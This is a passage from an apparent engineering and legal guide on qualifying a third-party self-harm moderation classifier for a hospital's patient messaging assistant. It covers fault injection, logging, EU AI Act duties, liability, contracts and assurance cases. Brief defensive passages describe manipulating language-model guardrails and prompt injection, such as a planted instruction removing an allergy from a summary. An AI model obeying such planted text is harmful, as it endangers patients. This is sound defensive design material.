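A guardrail component needs very little access. The moderation service needs only the text of a message to return a score, so the code that calls it doesn't need to read the patient's record, send messages or change its own threshold. The hospital should run downloaded models and libraries in a separate process, with no outgoing network connection and fixed limits on time and memory. A crash then can't stop the assistant, and a package that an attacker has tampered with can't send patients' messages elsewhere. The FDA similarly asks device makers whether their safety functions are isolated from new off-the-shelf software.

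Designing the system to tolerate guardrail failures matters more if the guardrail is itself a language model, because the people who write the text it reads may try to manipulate it. Such a guardrail should have no access to tools, and the assistant should treat any output other than an expected verdict as an error.

At start-up, the assistant should compare the model version or file hash, threshold, category, web address and error behaviour with the approved values. If any differs, it should warn an administrator and send messages to staff until someone corrects it.

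A filter may not run even when its settings look correct. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains that the filter doesn't run on some models if the customer calls them through a different programming interface. On Microsoft's support forum, one customer described saving a filter, trying to trigger every category and getting ordinary replies each time. The assistant should therefore also send itself two test messages at start-up, an obvious disclosure and a request for a parking permit, and confirm that only the first reaches the urgent queue.

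Repeating this every five minutes would reveal a broken connection after about a dozen real messages, but not a gradual loss of recall, because even a much worse model would catch the obvious disclosure.

A start-up check can't detect a change to a hosted model later in the day. Yang requested one model for 112 batches of judgments, and the supplier used a different version for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each response. If the service returns the model name, the hospital should compare it with the approved version on every call.

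For each message, the log should contain:

- a request number that the hospital assigns, and the time
- the model version that the service reported, and the settings in force
- the scores, any error and where the assistant sent the message
- when a nurse opened it and what she decided

With these records, a nurse who finds a disclosure in the ordinary queue can tell whether it scored 0.09, never reached the service, or got a high score that the assistant failed to act on. Each failure needs a different fix. A contributor to the *New feature* thread recommends using the same request number at every step and leaving the message text out of the log. The hospital can leave the text out because the message is already in the patient's record. But a list of patients with high self-harm scores is sensitive health information even without the messages, so the log needs the same protection as the record.

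### The load on the nurses

One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when referrals to a human counted as catches, and 9.8% when they didn't. The hospital's design depends on such referrals.

Suppose the service flags 196 of the month's 200 disclosures, and nurses overlook 2% of those flags or open them too late. About four more patients then get no prompt answer, which doubles the total. The clinicians' limit of 4 covers only unflagged disclosures, so the hospital needs a separate limit for late responses. It might require a nurse to open every flag within 30 minutes, and have the system page a second person if a flag is still unopened after 20.

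Nurses are more likely to overlook a real disclosure when, as here, most flags are false. The hospital can make the work easier by grouping messages from the same patient and showing the whole message with each flag. If nurses fall behind, the hospital should add staff before raising the threshold, because a higher threshold misses more patients.

A change in the number of flags can also be a sign of a fault. If flags arrived at a constant average rate through the day, a gap of four hours would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so a gap that long probably means something has broken. Nights are quieter, so the hospital should set the limit on gaps separately for each part of the day. A sudden jump to 80 flags a day also needs an explanation, such as a new model version or a changed setting.

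### Testing by causing failures

The hospital can't wait for a real outage to find out whether all this works. In fault injection, testers cause each failure deliberately and watch what the assistant does. They can replace the service with a small program that returns whatever they choose, then send a synthetic disclosure through the assistant each time:

| Fault | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|
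| No answer for 11 seconds | Send the message to the urgent queue after 10 |
| "Too many requests", 50 times in a row | Queue all 50 messages once each and slow its retries |
| A success code with an error in place of the scores | Treat the message as unscreened |
| The score field renamed, empty or set to "0,62" | Treat the message as unscreened |
| A disclosure after 7,900 harmless characters | Flag the message |
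| An unapproved model version | Warn an administrator and send messages to staff |
| A flagged reply that asks to cancel an appointment | Show nothing and leave the appointment alone |
| A flag that no nurse opens | Page a second person after 20 minutes |

Unlike the recall test, most of these tests don't need hundreds of trials. If the code drops a message when a field is missing, it will normally do so every time, so one attempt is enough to show it. Faults that depend on timing may not appear every time, so testers should repeat the tests for those under heavy traffic.

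The small program behaves only as the testers expect, but the real service may behave differently. The testers should repeat some tests with the real service by using an expired key, blocking the network connection and sending requests until they reach the quota. They should run the quota test from a separate account, because the live assistant may share the quota.

Testers should also combine faults that are likely to occur together. For example, disconnecting the hospital's internet link makes the moderation service unavailable and may also disable the paging system that alerts the nurse. The hospital would then need a local alarm or a telephone line that doesn't depend on that link.

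The FDA advises repeating the tests of the whole system when a component is new or modified, because outsiders can't see every path through the component's code. Fault-injection tests that don't involve staff run automatically in minutes, so the hospital can also repeat them every time it changes its own code.

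## Dividing responsibility between supplier and integrator

If the moderation service misses a disclosure and the patient comes to harm, the cause has to be found and fixed, and there may be a regulator to answer to and compensation to pay. Different parties can be responsible for each. For example, the supplier might repair its model while the hospital reports the incident and pays the patient. A contract can divide the work in almost any way, but it can't change who answers to the regulator. In the EU, it also can't stop an injured patient from claiming against either the supplier or the hospital.

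### Who does the work

Carmakers buy many of their safety parts from other companies. When a customer and a supplier share safety work, part 8 of ISO 26262 requires them to sign a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager on each side and states which company performs each safety activity, what information they must exchange, and how the supplier reports problems that could affect safety. Without this agreement, each company may assume that the other has tested for a particular failure.

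A guardrail supplier has usually finished most of its development before the hospital becomes a customer. The hospital can still use the same idea for the period when it relies on the service:

| Task | Supplier | Hospital | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a disclosure | Explains its own categories | Clinicians write the definition | Category definitions with examples |
| Set the threshold | Explains what the scores mean | Sets, tests and records it | Advice on suitable outputs |
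| Measure recall and false alarms | Tests each version and reports results by language | Tests on its own messages | Both sets of results |
| Change the model | Gives notice and keeps the old version running | Tests the new version and decides when to switch | Version name and list of changes |
| Handle an outage | Reports and repairs its own faults | Detects errors and sends messages to nurses | Fault notices |
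| Look for missed disclosures | Collects misses from all customers | Reads a sample of unflagged messages | Examples without patients' details, and known weaknesses |
| Investigate a harmful miss | Confirms the version and scores the message again | Leads the investigation | Request number, score and logs |
| Report to the authorities | Answers questions promptly | Makes the report | Facts about the model |
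| Read flags and contact patients | No part | Nurses, with a second person on call | Nothing |

The hospital should assign a named person to each of its own tasks. Looking for missed disclosures is the easiest task to neglect, because staff may assume the supplier monitors its own accuracy. The supplier can't do this alone, since it never learns what happened to the patient. Someone should also be responsible for the threshold, so that nobody falls back on the supplier's yes-or-no flag.

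Security agencies recommend a similar division. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with partner agencies from seven other countries, advises buyers of AI systems to set out shared responsibilities in the contract. It also advises buyers to make sure that direct and indirect suppliers report incidents when they discover them.

### When a guardrail counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of an AI system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer is whoever uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a hospital that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

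The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if either its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or its failure would endanger people or property.

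The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the two tests work. The system's provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a supplier that markets its filter as a way to keep forums clean could argue that it has no safety purpose. The other test depends on what happens when the component fails, so that argument doesn't help there. The Commission counts false negatives and drift as failures, and it counts preventing a protective response as a danger. A filter failure that keeps a nurse from seeing a disclosure fits that description well.

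Of the hospital's other two components, the injection detector qualifies if a planted instruction could remove an allergy from a summary, because the Commission includes cybersecurity components whose failure could endanger health. The anonymizer probably doesn't qualify, because a leaked transcript isn't ordinarily a safety hazard. The Commission includes serious psychological harm but excludes reputational harm and purely financial loss.

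A guardrail that is clearly a safety component makes the hospital's system high-risk only if the product it belongs to also requires an independent conformity assessment. Medical device software generally requires one from class IIa upwards, so the classification depends on whether the assistant is a medical device and, if so, in which class. A manufacturer that sells a regulated product under its own name with the guardrail inside it counts as the provider of that safety component. The supplier doesn't take on the provider's duties just because it trained the classifier.

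A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, including triage of emergency patients. In its commentary on the draft guidelines, Osborne Clarke suggests that a mental health chatbot that assesses urgency and directs the response to a crisis could be in scope, while tools for managing appointments are excluded. The hospital's assistant does some of both. Its specification forbids ranking flagged cases, but it still determines which messages a nurse reads within minutes and which can wait two days. The hospital should plan on the assistant being high-risk unless its lawyers find good reason to conclude otherwise.

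The guidelines don't settle the point, because they are a draft and won't be binding even when final. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The draft also predates the amendments, though its explanation of a safety function closely matches the definition that became law.

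The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems:

| Situation | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of a listed use, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as a regulated product or its safety component | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in service and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

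Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same dates. A hospital that launches its assistant in 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements for some time, but replacing the moderation service later might count as a significant design change. The hospital also can't yet rely on a full set of official standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

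### What the supplier must agree to in writing

Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model, tool, service or component used in it must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the assistant is high-risk, the hospital can't meet this requirement by accepting terms that promise no information.

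July's amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The wording covers "providers and operators". That probably includes the maker of a moderation classifier, because the classifier is itself an AI system, but it might not include the seller of an ordinary software tool.

The duty doesn't apply to a supplier that makes a component available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Microsoft's Presidio has an MIT licence and should qualify. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is less certain. Meta's Llama licence lets people download and modify the model, but companies with a very large number of users must ask for a separate licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat such a limit as incompatible with open-source status. If the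 exception applies, the hospital still has all its own duties, but the supplier doesn't have to help it meet them.

The Act doesn't list what the supplier must provide. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes lists for several of the provider's duties. To support claims about accuracy, the supplier might explain how performance varies between kinds of input, what could make it deteriorate and how the company tested it. For monitoring, it would pass on newly discovered weaknesses. After a serious incident, it would report related incidents at other customers, which the hospital has no other way of learning about.

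Schnurr would limit these requests to information that the provider needs to meet a particular legal duty. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more information the provider could reasonably request. By that measure, the hospital has a strong case for requesting recall figures in Polish but a weak case for requesting the model's source code. He suggests that suppliers could show very sensitive material to a trusted third party, though he notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate basis for sending it to a regulator instead of the customer.

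He also thinks that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms and so avoid the duty. Such a statement wouldn't protect a supplier whose marketing or conduct showed that it had accepted the use. This is a proposal, and Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. (The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels research centre, and several of its corporate members, including Microsoft, gave support or input.)

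If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital that overlooks such a clause in a supplier's terms may not get the help it was counting on.

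The supplier may depend on another company's model. Schnurr recommends passing information through existing contracts, so that the hospital asks its supplier and the supplier asks the model's developer. That is practical, but Article 25(4) doesn't clearly require the developer to answer, so the hospital should make its supplier responsible for getting those answers. The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission also planned guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

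The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is useful even to organisations it doesn't cover. It requires manufacturers of digital products to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including open-source ones, and to tell a component's maintainer about vulnerabilities they find. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. It doesn't cover medical devices, and it probably doesn't cover a tool that a hospital builds only for itself. The EU confirmed in its amendments that a company selling a high-risk assistant can also satisfy the AI Act's security requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

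The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025. It requires their technology contracts to cover service levels, help during incidents, cooperation with regulators and termination. If a service supports a critical function, the contract must also include audit and inspection rights, notice of developments that could affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends. A hospital can use the same list in its own contracts, and a supplier that already sells to banks has agreed to such terms before.

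### Who pays under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An assistant launched in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies it later.

The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable.

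If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts will have to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, among other circumstances, when they decide whether the product is defective. This applies closely to guardrails. A patient could argue that every missed disclosure is such a failure, and the supplier would answer that nobody is entitled to expect a classifier to catch everything. No court has ruled on this, so the hospital can't assume that meeting its 98% target would defeat a claim.

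A hospital that develops software for its own use can count as the software's manufacturer. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's highest court, applying the old directive, rejected an argument similar to one such a hospital might make, that it provides care rather than products. Danish public hospitals had made a defective fluid and used it to flush a donor kidney.

The supplier is liable as well if its component was defective, the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use, and it made the whole product defective. The supplier has a defence if the fault lies in the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates still under its control. The supplier of a hosted service still controls the model, but Meta can't change a file on the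 hospital's computer, so the hospital would have a harder time blaming Meta for a missing update.

When the hospital and the supplier are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. Their contract with each other can't exclude or cap what they owe the patient, although it can affect how they share the cost afterwards. Courts can also order them to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if a defendant refuses. Poor logs can therefore harm a hospital's legal defence as well as its own investigation.

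### Component suppliers in American courts

American product liability law varies by state. When the defendant supplied only a component, many courts look to section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary by the American Law Institute. The supplier is liable if the component is defective in itself and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the design of the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Merely building a component to the buyer's specification doesn't count as taking a substantial part.

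In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also allowed the claim against Google as a component manufacturer, because the mother alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app.

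That ruling addressed whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Google disputed them, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was liable. The ruling is still a warning to suppliers that an AI model can count as a component for this purpose. It is weaker support for suing the seller of a standard moderation service who does not know of the hospital.

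*Raine v. OpenAI*, which a family filed in August 2025 over the death of a 16-year-old, concerns the company's own chatbot. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm and that the company didn't end the conversations or alert anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is right, the classifier detected the danger and the company failed to act on its scores. An integrator that failed to act on a third-party classifier's scores in the same way could hardly blame the component.

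Section 5 also gives suppliers a reason not to help with integration. A supplier that helps the hospital choose categories, tune thresholds and design the urgent queue makes the assistant safer, but it also looks more like a participant in the integration. The hospital should still ask for this help, though in return it may have to accept that the supplier only advises and the hospital makes the final decision.

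### What standard terms promise

Suppliers' standard terms put most of the risk on the customer. Presidio, for example, is licensed "without warranty of any kind". Under commercial terms, a supplier may promise that a service will work broadly as its documentation describes, but if the documentation gives no recall figure, a service that misses one disclosure in ten still meets those terms.

Liability caps are usually tied to fees. The standard business terms that OpenAI and AWS published in 2025 limited most liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Since OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, a customer who used nothing else could recover almost nothing under the contract.

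Microsoft's terms for its online services have included a clause on "High-Risk Use", meaning any use in which a failure could cause death or serious injury. Microsoft allows such uses, but the customer must design its system so that people stay reasonably safe when the service fails, bear the risk, and indemnify Microsoft against third-party claims. AWS has stated that its AI services aren't intended for critical systems whose failure could cause serious injury or death.

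These clauses use "high-risk" in an everyday sense that differs from the AI Act's, so an assistant could be high-risk under Microsoft's terms but not under the Act. The hospital should ask the supplier in writing whether it permits this use, and whether its terms are meant to exclude systems that are high-risk under the Act.

Suppliers offer indemnities mostly for claims that their product infringes a copyright or patent. Customers often have to indemnify the supplier against claims arising from the customer's own applications. An injured patient's claim fits the customer's indemnity much better than the supplier's. Terms change often, so the hospital should keep a dated copy of the version it accepted.

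### One missed disclosure

Suppose a hospital in the EU launches its assistant in January 2028 and treats it as an emergency triage system. It pays its supplier €500 a month for moderation. In March, a patient writes that he has been saving up his tablets. The moderation service scores the message 0.06, below the threshold of 0.10, and no nurse opens it. Two days later he takes an overdose and survives with permanent liver damage. His losses come to €900,000.

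The hospital leads the investigation, as its responsibility table specifies. It finds the request number, score and model version in its log, and asks the supplier to confirm the version and rescore the message.

The hospital must also report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Until it has informed the authority, it mustn't alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the hospital has reason to think the assistant presents a continuing risk, it must also suspend its use. The supplier's main duty under the AI Act is to give the help that the written agreement specifies.

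Who pays depends on what the investigation finds:

| Finding | The patient's claim | The hospital's claim against the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The approved version worked as it had in testing | Possible against both, if a court considers the assistant or the service defective | Probably none under the contract, since the supplier broke no promise |
| The supplier had replaced the model without notice, and recall had fallen | Strong against the supplier, and possible against the hospital too | Good if the contract required notice, but subject to the cap |
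| The hospital's code had cut off the sentence about tablets | Strong against the hospital | None, and the supplier may demand an indemnity |

If the supplier replaced the model without notice, the hospital still has to show that the change caused a particular miss. Suppose recall fell from 98% to 91%, and misses rose from 4 a month to 18. The old version would have missed at most 4 of those 18, so the change caused at least 14 of them, or 78%, and probably caused the one in question. If recall had fallen only to 97%, there would be 6 misses a month, and the change might have caused only 2 of them. The hospital would then need to run the missed message through the old version, which it can do only if the supplier has kept it.

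Even if the hospital proves its case, the cap may limit what it recovers from the supplier to twelve months' fees, or €6,000. If the patient recovers the full €900,000 from the hospital and the cap applies, the hospital bears €894,000. The patient could instead have claimed the €900,000 from the supplier, and the cap wouldn't have reduced his claim. The supplier might then have tried to recover part of it from the hospital under the indemnity.

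In the United States, the patient would probably sue the hospital for negligence. To claim against the supplier under section 5, the patient would have to show that the service itself was defective or that the supplier played a substantial part in building the assistant. An unannounced drop in recall would be useful evidence of a defect, and much stronger evidence than an ordinary miss by a general-purpose service.

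### Clauses to negotiate

| Clause | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Written confirmation that the supplier knows the service screens patients' messages for self-harm and allows it |
| Version | A named version in every response, and no change to it without notice |
| Notice of changes | 90 days before a new version or a withdrawal, with both versions available in the meantime |
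| Notice of problems | One hour for outages, and two working days for security incidents or a newly discovered fall in recall |
| Performance | A minimum recall and maximum false positive rate on an agreed test set, at a stated threshold |
| Information | Results by language, known weaknesses, underlying models and subcontractors, updated with each version |
| Testing | Permission to send harmful test messages, deliberately cause errors and share results with regulators |
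| Incidents | Answers within five working days, and the old version kept for twelve months so that the supplier can score messages again |
| Audit | Yearly access for an independent auditor, and a further audit after a serious incident |
| Liability | A separate, higher cap for claims over injury, and an indemnity for harm from unannounced changes |
| Ending the contract | The right to leave if a new version fails the hospital's test, with six months' continued service |

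The times follow from the hospital's own tasks. A new acceptance test with 313 disclosures takes about 435 hours of reading, or more than five weeks for two full-time readers, and the hospital still has to set a threshold and make a decision. Ninety days allows for that. Five working days for incident questions leaves the hospital time to use the answers in a report due within 15 days. (How well suppliers keep to notice periods is a matter for change control, and the contract also needs the data protection terms that apply to any service receiving patients' text.)

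The contract needs a separate clause on testing because a supplier might mistake hundreds of test messages about suicide for abuse of the service and suspend the account mid-test. That would also take the live assistant offline.

The supplier can't realistically promise 98% recall on the hospital's live messages, because it doesn't control what patients write or how the hospital counts misses. It is fairer to base the promise on an agreed set of test messages. This set should stay out of the supplier's training data and contain enough disclosures to support the 98% figure.

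Many suppliers will refuse to let each customer inspect their offices, but several hospitals could share one auditor, who examines the test records and reports only the findings. If the supplier will concede only a few points, the hospital should prioritize notice of changes and help after incidents over a higher liability cap, because earlier notice might prevent an injury rather than compensate the hospital for it.

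### If the supplier won't negotiate

A small clinic that signs up through a website will rarely get any of these clauses. It can still write to the supplier, describe the intended use and ask whether the terms allow it. If its system is high-risk in the EU, it can cite Article 25(4) and ask for the supplier's standard agreement for such customers. A large supplier may well prefer to write one document for everyone rather than answer each clinic separately.

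Buying as a group gives clinics more leverage. A regional health authority or purchasing body could negotiate once for fifty of them. A clinic could also buy through a reseller that has already agreed better terms with the supplier, provided those terms extend to the reseller's customers. The clinic should read its contract with the reseller closely, because the reseller may promise prompt notice without having any right to receive notice from the supplier.

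If the guardrail's weights are downloadable, the clinic can leave several clauses out of the contract, because it keeps the file and can score a disputed message again years later. However, an open-source supplier may owe the clinic no information, and the licence normally disclaims all warranties.

Insurance can cover some of the costs that a supplier won't accept. The clinic should give the insurer a written description of the assistant and ask about exclusions for AI, because a general malpractice policy may not cover software that the clinic built. Insurance is no substitute for being told about changes, so a clinic that can neither get notice of them nor detect a decline in performance itself should still choose a downloadable model.

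## Deciding whether to accept the component and recording why

The hospital now has a specification, the supplier's documents, test results, an integration design and a contract. Someone has to decide whether these justify relying on the moderation service and record the reasons so that a person who wasn't involved can check them.

### The assurance case

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, also called a safety case when it concerns safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an assurance case as claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Each claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims, and together they support one top claim.

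The hospital's top claim should name a version and a use. It might be that version 2.1 of the moderation service, at a threshold of 0.10, leaves on average no more than 4 of the hospital's disclosures a month unflagged, and that a nurse promptly sees the rest. "The moderation service is safe" would give a reviewer nothing to check. Five sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
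|---|---|---|
| The requirement is correct | The clinicians' definition of a disclosure and their reasons for the limit of 4 | Disclosures may rise above 200 a month |
| The service performs well enough | The acceptance test on the hospital's own messages | Few of the test disclosures were in Polish |
| The assistant tolerates failures | Fault-injection results | Nobody has rehearsed a nine-hour outage |
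| The hospital controls changes | The contract's notice period and a version name in every response | The supplier has never had to give notice under this contract |
| Someone is responsible for each task | A signed list of names and duties | Night cover depends on two people |

All five have to hold for the top claim to stand.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't justify confidence in very low failure rates, such as one in a billion demands, because it would take too many tests. The hospital needs only a miss rate below 2%, so a test can support the performance sub-claim. Under that sub-claim, the hospital should list the conditions for a valid test, such as random sampling and correct labels, with evidence for each.

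Some researchers propose calculating a single confidence score for the whole argument. NASA (2016) examined such methods and concluded that they need validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to deploy a critical system. The hospital should describe the doubts in words so that the person deciding can see them.

### Recording doubts

Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters (reasons to think a claim is false) from undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt the support for it). If nurses found nine missed disclosures in the ordinary queue in one month, that would rebut the claim about recall. If the hospital learned that its labelling clinicians had seen the service's scores, that would undercut the claim. Recall might still be 98%, but the test would no longer be good evidence of it.

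Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported until the team has refuted each doubt about it or accepted the doubt as residual. Every claim that depends on it also counts as unsupported, so one open question about the labels leaves the top claim unsupported. This is strict, but it stops a team from discounting a serious doubt because it has plenty of favourable evidence.

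*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for these records. Each card names the affected claim, describes the doubt and gives its source, which helps a reader tell an observed problem from a hypothetical one. The hospital should also record who is dealing with the doubt and, if it remains, who accepted it.

### The qualification file

The qualification file holds the assurance case and the evidence behind it. The hospital needs one for each component, because the anonymizer's evidence has almost nothing in common with the moderation service's. For the moderation service, it would contain:

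| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | Top claim, decision, conditions, expiry date and signature |
| Identity | Product, version, threshold, category and other settings |
| Requirement | Definition of a disclosure, limits, who set them, and simpler controls considered |
| Supplier evidence | Documents, known weaknesses, other customers' experience and contract terms |
| Tests | Pass rule and the date someone wrote it, sampling method, counts by group, and every attempt, including failures |
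| Integration | Fault-injection results and the approved configuration |
| Hazard table | Each hazard with its requirement, control and test result |
| Doubts | The defeater cards |
| Open actions | Each task with a name and a deadline |

The hazard table follows the FDA, which asks manufacturers to trace each hazard to design requirements and test reports. It also suggests searching the literature and the internet for other users' experience. The list of open actions comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the US standards institute's process for approving information systems.

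The decision and the argument for it should fit on a few pages, with references to the details. Patients' messages should stay in a protected store, so the hospital can show the file to an outside reviewer without disclosing them.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Accept | Every sub-claim has evidence for this version in this use, the component passed its tests, and the person deciding accepts the remaining doubts |
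| Accept with restrictions | The evidence supports a narrower use, and the system enforces the restriction |
| Accept for a limited time | Specific evidence is missing, extra protection covers the gap, and the acceptance expires on a set date |
| Reject | The component fails a critical requirement, or evidence for it is missing, and no available control brings the risk within the limit |

A restriction works only if the assistant enforces it. If the hospital accepts the service only for English and Spanish, the assistant has to route messages in any other language to staff, because patients won't know about the restriction.

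For limited acceptance, the hospital can use a rule from banking. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model before they first use it, but recognises that a bank may urgently need a model before it can do so. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

The rejection rule is consistent with the FDA's position that off-the-shelf software may be unsuitable if its development can't be assured and the remaining risk is unacceptable.

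According to extracts published by Rise8, a software company, NIST's framework also has an "authorization to use", which lets one organisation rely on another's approval package. A second hospital could therefore reuse the first one's evidence on outages and security, but it would still have to measure recall on its own patients' messages.

### Who should decide

NIST requires a senior official to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so that one person is accountable. At the hospital this could be the medical director, who answers for patients' care and can refuse to launch the assistant. Powell and Oswald found that approvers may be reluctant to take that responsibility when nobody understands the whole system. One of their interviewees suggested that a board of people from several disciplines advise the senior officer. For the moderation service, that board would need at least a nurse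 who works the urgent queue, a psychiatrist, an engineer and someone who understands the statistics.

The product team shouldn't make the decision or be the only one to review the evidence. It chose the threshold, designed the test and probably promised a launch date, so it has an incentive to treat a near miss as a pass. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. Reviewers, including outside consultants, therefore need the power to delay the launch if they find an error.

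A small clinic can do this without a separate department, because the guidance places more weight on how rigorous the review is than on how the organisation is structured. The clinic could exchange reviewers with a neighbouring clinic.

Someone outside the product team should challenge the hospital's safety case to keep the review independent, but nurses should help write it. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes a safety case written without the people who used the equipment. Haddon-Cave is the judge who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, when leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe and all 14 people on board died. Britain's defence ministry had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturers. The engineers and crews at its base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed.

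### The decision on version 2.1

Suppose version 2.1 misses 4 of the 313 disclosures in the acceptance test and wrongly flags 18 of 3,000 harmless messages. It passes on false alarms but fails on missed disclosures, because the pass rule allowed only 2 misses. It fails even though its estimated recall of 98.7% (309 out of 313) is above the target.

With 4 misses in 313, the hospital can be 95% confident only that recall is at least 97.1%. At 97.1%, the service would miss nearly 6 disclosures a month. A service with a true recall of 98% would do at least this well about a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't show whether version 2.1 meets the target.

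Two of the missed messages were in English and scored 0.08 and 0.03. The other two were in Polish and scored 0.07 and 0.02. The hospital compares three responses:

| Response | Effect on the four misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test again with the same settings | None | 435 hours of reading for another 313 disclosures |
| Lower the threshold to 0.05 | Catches two | The same new test, and about 900 more false alarms a month |
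| Have Polish speakers read all Polish messages | Catches two | The same new test, and about 14 hours of reading a month, with someone on call at night |

More testing alone is a poor choice. If the true recall is 98.7%, the service has about a 24% chance of passing another test of the same size. Raising that chance to nearly 80% would take about 2,000 disclosures, which is ten months of mail and 2,800 hours of reading.

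A lower threshold would push false alarms above the limit of 1,000 a month and cut the share of flags that are correct from about 25% to 12%.

The second control can be human review rather than another filter, which would need its own qualification. If 5% of the mail is in Polish, Polish speakers would have to read about 5,000 messages a month. They would probably miss disclosures for different reasons than the classifier does.

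Either of the last two responses would have left 2 misses in 313, which looks like a pass. But the hospital would have chosen the change after seeing which messages the service missed, so it has to test the new arrangement on fresh disclosures. If the change really halves the misses, the chance of passing is about two in three. (An estimate based on four messages is very rough.)

The medical director keeps the threshold at 0.10, adds the Polish readers and accepts version 2.1 for 90 days. For the new test, staff will have to read all the mail for about 47 days to find 313 new disclosures. She requires them to read it as it arrives and pass any disclosure straight to a nurse, which also protects patients while the evidence is incomplete.

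If she had simply rejected version 2.1, the old version would have stayed in place with its 20 misses a month. Whoever rejects a component should always record what will run instead.

If the new arrangement misses more than 2 of the 313 disclosures, the acceptance ends. The hospital then has to hire more nurses and try the lower threshold, find another product, or have staff read everything. The hospital must keep the results of both tests on file, because a service with exactly 98% recall has about a 5% chance of passing each time the hospital tests it.

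### How a reviewer can check the file

A reviewer with one afternoon will learn more by tracing one important claim to its source than by skimming the whole file:

1. Pick a claim that would put patients at risk if it were false, such as recall of at least 98%.
2. Find the test behind it and recalculate the result from the raw counts.
3. Check that the hospital wrote the pass rule before the test, and ask how many tests it ran.
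4. Compare the version, threshold, languages and patients in the test with those in the live system.
5. Send a synthetic disclosure through the assistant, and watch what the nurse does with it.
6. Take a real miss from the log and see whether the file lists that kind of failure.

Step 4 might produce this:

| | In the test | In the live system | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.1 | 2.1 | The evidence applies |
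| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.20 | The measured recall doesn't apply, and the true figure is probably lower |
| Languages | English, Spanish, Polish | Ukrainian as well | The hospital has no evidence for Ukrainian |
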